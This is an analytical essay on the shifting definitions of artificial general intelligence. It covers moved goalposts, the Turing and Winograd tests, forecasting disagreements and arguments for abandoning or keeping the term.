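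The philosopher W. B. Gallie held that competent people will never stop disagreeing about how to apply some concepts in politics, art and morality, because applying them involves a value judgement as well as a description. He called these concepts "essentially contested". For example, two people may agree on every fact about a country's elections and courts and still dispute whether it is a democracy. Aguilera Briones finds several features of such concepts in AGI. The term expresses approval, has many parts and is open to revision, and the rival parties know that others use it differently. He leaves open whether they also share an agreed example of AGI, as Gallie required. If the comparison holds, better machines alone will not end the argument. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) also attributes the lack of an agreed definition to conflicting values.

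### The record of changes

The table lists changes that have both an earlier and a later text. In the last row, different people wrote the two texts.

| Who | Earlier standard | Later standard | Kind of change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas Hofstadter | 1979: a program that can beat anyone at chess will have general intelligence | 1996: chess does not require thought | Criterion dropped | Stricter |
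| Nils Nilsson | 2005, at first: programs must perform people's ordinary jobs | 2005, revised: they need only be capable of automating them | Lower pass mark | Looser |
| Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern | 2012: answering Winograd schemas well would show what people call thinking | 2022: machines passed without acquiring common sense | New reading of a pass | Stricter |
| Metaculus | 2020: a system that passes four tests is "an artificial general intelligence" | By 2023: it is "weakly general" | New word for the old criterion | Stricter use of the name |
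| OpenAI | 2018: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | 2023: "generally smarter than humans" | New criterion | Unclear |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | 2018: the Charter's definition | 2023: able to generate about $100 billion in profits | New criterion for a contract | Not comparable |
| Jensen Huang | 2023: passes tests of normal human intelligence | March 2026: creates an app briefly worth $1 billion | New criterion | Looser on breadth |
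| Shane Legg | 2007: achieves goals in a wide range of environments | 2026: compared with ordinary people on ten faculties | New criterion for measurement | Not comparable |
| Survey writers | Müller and Bostrom: most professions, as well as a typical human | AI Impacts: every task, better and more cheaply than workers | New criterion under the old name | Stricter |

The changes go both ways, and several have no clear direction. The table can't show how common each kind is, because it contains only cases that somebody happened to document. It does rule out the simplest versions of the first two accounts, in which everyone's standard has moved the same way.

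Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, is the clearest example of the AI effect. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would also be able to say it was bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry. He warned in the same chapter that his opinions might change. In February 1996 Deep Blue won the first game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The Spokesman-Review quoted Hofstadter's reaction: "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He now ranked music and literature above chess. He changed his view even though he already knew about the AI effect, having repeated in the 1979 book a joke that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet.

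Other parts of the AI-effect account fit the dates less well. Krašovec writes that denial always follows a machine's success, but Jefferson objected to thinking machines in 1949, when machines had almost no successes. Scientific American presents the concept of AGI itself as a result of the rising bar, but Gubrud used the term because he was worried about arms races, and Goertzel because he wanted a name for a research goal.

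Marcus also reverses the order of OpenAI's public definitions. He describes a drift from its February 2023 definition, "generally smarter than humans", towards economic definitions such as the one in the Charter. But OpenAI published the Charter in April 2018, so in public it moved away from an economic definition. Marcus jokes that Apple's iPhones achieved AGI long ago by the standard of OpenAI's secret profit threshold, and his case is stronger there.

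Marcus also accuses Agüera y Arcas and Norvig of redefining AGI to fit the models of 2023. This is evidence that their standard was low, but he quotes no earlier, stricter definition by either of them to show that they had lowered it. Part of the dispute is about the models' abilities rather than the definition of AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed that the models could do almost any information task competently, and Marcus replied that the models could not reliably write a biography without inventing facts.

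Marcus's wording has stayed the same, but it has no pass mark. "Comparable" reliability could mean making as many mistakes as an average office worker or as few as a good surgeon, and he could switch between these standards without changing the definition. The tasks he has proposed are easier to check. In a bet he offered Elon Musk, he and Davis asked for a machine that could explain the characters' motives in a film or a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, and translate arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can verify. He has proposed tests of this kind of comprehension since 2014, so he did not invent them in response to ChatGPT.

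### When the critics change and the criteria don't

Definitions of AGI in public debate can seem to become stricter even if no participant changes theirs. Suppose that 100 researchers each have a fixed standard: 30 require good conversation, 30 require high exam scores and 40 require months of independent work. Once machines can talk and pass exams, the first 60 no longer have a reason to deny that the machines are AGI. Journalists looking for a sceptic will find only people who require independent work, and readers may conclude that sceptics have raised the standard.

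Asking the other 60 for their current views would show whether the standard has changed. If they agree that AGI has arrived, the standard is the same and different people are speaking. People have changed their standard if many of the 60 have joined the 40. Nobody has published such a count. Few researchers committed in writing to a test that machines later passed, so the same names, especially Hofstadter's, come up often.

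Prominent critics, including Searle, Block and French, objected to the Turing test decades before GPT-4.5 passed it, so a sceptic who repeats Searle's argument today has not changed the criterion, even though the argument may be wrong.

Some critics hold a standard that never changes because no machine could meet it. The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine* argues that a computer can do whatever people know how to instruct it to do, so each new feat shows that people have become better at instructing computers. This position is consistent, but a critic who holds it will not learn anything about AGI from a test result.

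### When changing the test is justified

When a machine unexpectedly passes a test of general intelligence, the result can be evidence about the machine or about the test. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a machine is generally intelligent, and that a generally intelligent machine would pass the test 90% of the time. If a machine without general intelligence would pass only 1% of the time, a pass raises the 10% to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.009), or about 91%. If such a machine would pass half the time, a pass raises the 10% to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.45), or about 17%. A critic who estimated 1% before the test and 50% afterwards has avoided the conclusion that the machine is probably generally intelligent, unless there is separate evidence that the test was easy to pass without general intelligence.

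The best evidence of that kind is the machine's failure at a related task that anyone with the ability in question could do. It also helps if the critic said beforehand what the test was meant to measure, would apply the same objection to a person, and says what result would count next time.

In 1958, Newell and his colleagues described what they hoped chess would reveal and how a machine might play well without revealing it. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, lists things Deep Blue could not do, such as answer the question "What is checkmate?" or say whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. A person who plays at that level can do both. Davis wrote this after Kasparov had won the 1996 match, and added that his point would stand even if a later program won. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 and the point still stood, so dropping chess as a sufficient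 test was justified.

The computer scientist John McCarthy thought that research on chess had also gone wrong. A Russian colleague had called chess the fruit fly of AI, because geneticists study fruit flies for convenience. McCarthy replied that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing. Programmers had found that they won more games by using faster computers than by imitating human thought better, so chess became a poorer test of what it was supposed to measure.

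Time's *how hard is chess* gives a weaker reason than Davis's for dropping chess. When a calculator does arithmetic, people conclude that arithmetic doesn't require a mind, and the article applies the same reasoning to chess. This argument would apply to any task, so it can't help anyone choose a better test. Davis's objection to Deep Blue is specific enough that a later machine could overcome it. It doesn't apply to a current language model, which can explain checkmate.

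After Deep Blue's win, Bringsjord proposed creativity as the true test of a computer's intelligence and gave writing fiction as an example, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*. He had a reason for what looks like a retreat to whatever machines could not yet do. Chess can in theory be reduced to a series of mathematical operations, and he thought creativity was much more elusive. By 2003 he was recommending established psychological tests, including tests of creativity, which gave critics less freedom in how they judged a machine's story.

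Hofstadter's later position shows how a change of purpose can look like a change of standard. In a profile excerpted in Longreads' *the man who would teach machines to think*, he says we learn nothing from Deep Blue about how people play chess. That is a good reason for someone who studies human thought to lose interest in the machine, but it has no bearing on a definition of AGI based on what machines can do.

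**The Turing test.** The case for replacing the five-minute version is strong, because Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk and the AI agents of the time could not reliably do simple office work. Someone who had accepted five minutes of conversation as proof of AGI could reasonably ask for a longer and harder test, and Kurzweil and Kapor had already written rules for one in 2002. Claiming that conversation never mattered would be less reasonable, since no one has yet reported a machine's results under those rules.

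The lack of attention in 2025 is poor evidence that the definitions became stricter. By then the public had been talking to ChatGPT for more than two years, and many people may have already assumed that a chatbot could pass for human in a five-minute conversation, whatever they thought that proved.

**The Winograd Schema Challenge.** The justification is only partial for this test. Davis, Morgenstern and their colleagues could point out that people had guessed the answers to 37 of the 273 questions from word associations. But a machine that got those 37 right and guessed randomly on the other 236 would score only about 57%, while the best model of 2019 scored 90.1%.

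Their other evidence was that popular models did no better than chance when they had to get both sentences of a pair right. Those models had no special training, unlike the one that scored 90.1%. That model got about 27 questions wrong, so even if each mistake was in a different pair, it would have got about 80% of the pairs right. Critics can still object that it had trained on some 44,000 similar problems, which no person needs to do. This is fair if the test was meant to measure common sense that carries over to other tasks. However, Levesque and his colleagues had set no limit on training, so critics added this condition after the model passed.

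### What the confusion costs

Forecasts that use different definitions can't be compared. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes that much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from differences in definition. In late 2026, a journalist could have correctly cited 2027, 2047 or 2116 as the expected date. Metaculus's median for weakly general AI was 2027, while AI researchers' medians were 2047 for the automation of all tasks and 2116 for the automation of all occupations. On one forum, a reader asked why people were still forecasting "weak" AGI when Microsoft's researchers had already seen "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Another reader explained that the forecast was about a list of tests.

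A claim can also be true under one definition and false under another. Marcus imagines a company that replaces every job, one at a time, with a program built for that job. Together the programs would outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and so arguably meet the definition in OpenAI's Charter. But none of them could learn a job it wasn't built for, so they would fail any definition that requires flexibility. They would be much like Muehlhauser's "Kludge AI", but more profitable.

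The choice of definition can greatly benefit whoever makes it. Aguilera Briones points out that the date when someone can say AGI has arrived may affect company valuations, research budgets and regulation. Fletcher and Khan call the companies' definitions "political instruments". In their reading, OpenAI's definition directs attention to economic work and Google DeepMind's to cognitive tasks, while Microsoft treats AGI as one point in a longer process.

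### Dropping AGI as a goal, or keeping a loose term

Some researchers would rather stop aiming at AGI than repair the definition. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- **Illusion of consensus:** people use the same word and assume they share a goal.
- **Bad science:** vague concepts make claims hard to refute, and researchers can present exploratory results as confirmation of a theory.
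- **Presumed neutrality:** a definition looks purely technical but contains judgements about which abilities are worth having. They give Legg and Hutter's measure as an example.
- **Goal lottery:** money, prestige or luck decides which goals researchers adopt.
- **Generality debt:** developers call a tool "general" and postpone deciding what it is for and how to test it.
- **Exclusion:** the people a technology will affect, and experts from other fields, have little say in its goals.

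They recommend naming specific goals, pursuing many of them at once, and including more communities and disciplines in choosing them. If the field must have a single overall goal, they suggest that it be to support and benefit people.

The history of the definitions is good evidence for the first trap. In 2023, readers of OpenAI's website would not have guessed that its contract with Microsoft defined AGI by profits. The other traps depend less on the term "AGI". Companies could chase benchmark scores and ignore the public just as easily while building "superintelligence" or "agents". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues claim only that AGI aggravates these problems, and they don't measure by how much. Their alternative goal is at least as vague as AGI, since people disagree about what benefits people. They answer that there are established ways to study whether a technology meets people's needs.

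They concede that they can't rule out the reply that better definitions would be enough. They credit the "Levels of AGI" paper with bringing disagreements into the open, and note that its levels resemble the standard levels of driving automation. They still reject this approach because, in their view, people usually want AGI as a goal to unify the field, and the words "intelligence" and "general" encourage hype however carefully a researcher defines them.

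They are also somewhat sceptical of Chollet's ARC puzzles, which they think have become one more score to chase. They quote his rule that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for humans and impossible for AI. With this rule, people at least know in advance that the tests will change. But failing to find such a task doesn't prove that none exists, so a critic could always ask for another year of searching.

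Goldfeder and colleagues also want a new target. They argue that a definition limited to human abilities isn't truly general, and that true generality is impossible because of a theorem that no single learning method works best on every problem. The theorem is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because most definitions require a machine to do well at many tasks people care about, not to be the best at every possible problem. Their objection that a definition is unusable without a way to assess it is harder to answer.

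*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that the vagueness of AGI helps explain the investment in it. A promise about an undefined machine at an unspecified date is almost impossible to check, so it can attract money for longer than ordinary hype. After a failure, backers can describe a vague product differently and carry on, which is harder with a well-defined product such as insulin. The study interprets statements by people in the industry and doesn't test whether investors would have put in less money if the goal had been clearer.

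There is also a case for keeping the term loose. In MIRI's 2013 article, Muehlhauser gave numbers and self-driving cars as examples of subjects where useful work came before a precise definition. Disagreement can even be useful. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite research which holds that arguing about the concept of privacy lets it adapt to new technology. In Irving's comparison, travellers who are still far from their destination can share a road without agreeing on an address. A conference or a research field can use "AGI" loosely without much harm.

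Contracts, forecasts and laws need a specific criterion, and some of the organisations with the most at stake have stopped relying on the term "AGI" to provide one. OpenAI and Microsoft now use fixed dates for rights that had depended on AGI. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for automated AI research, which the company can assess without deciding whether the system is AGI.
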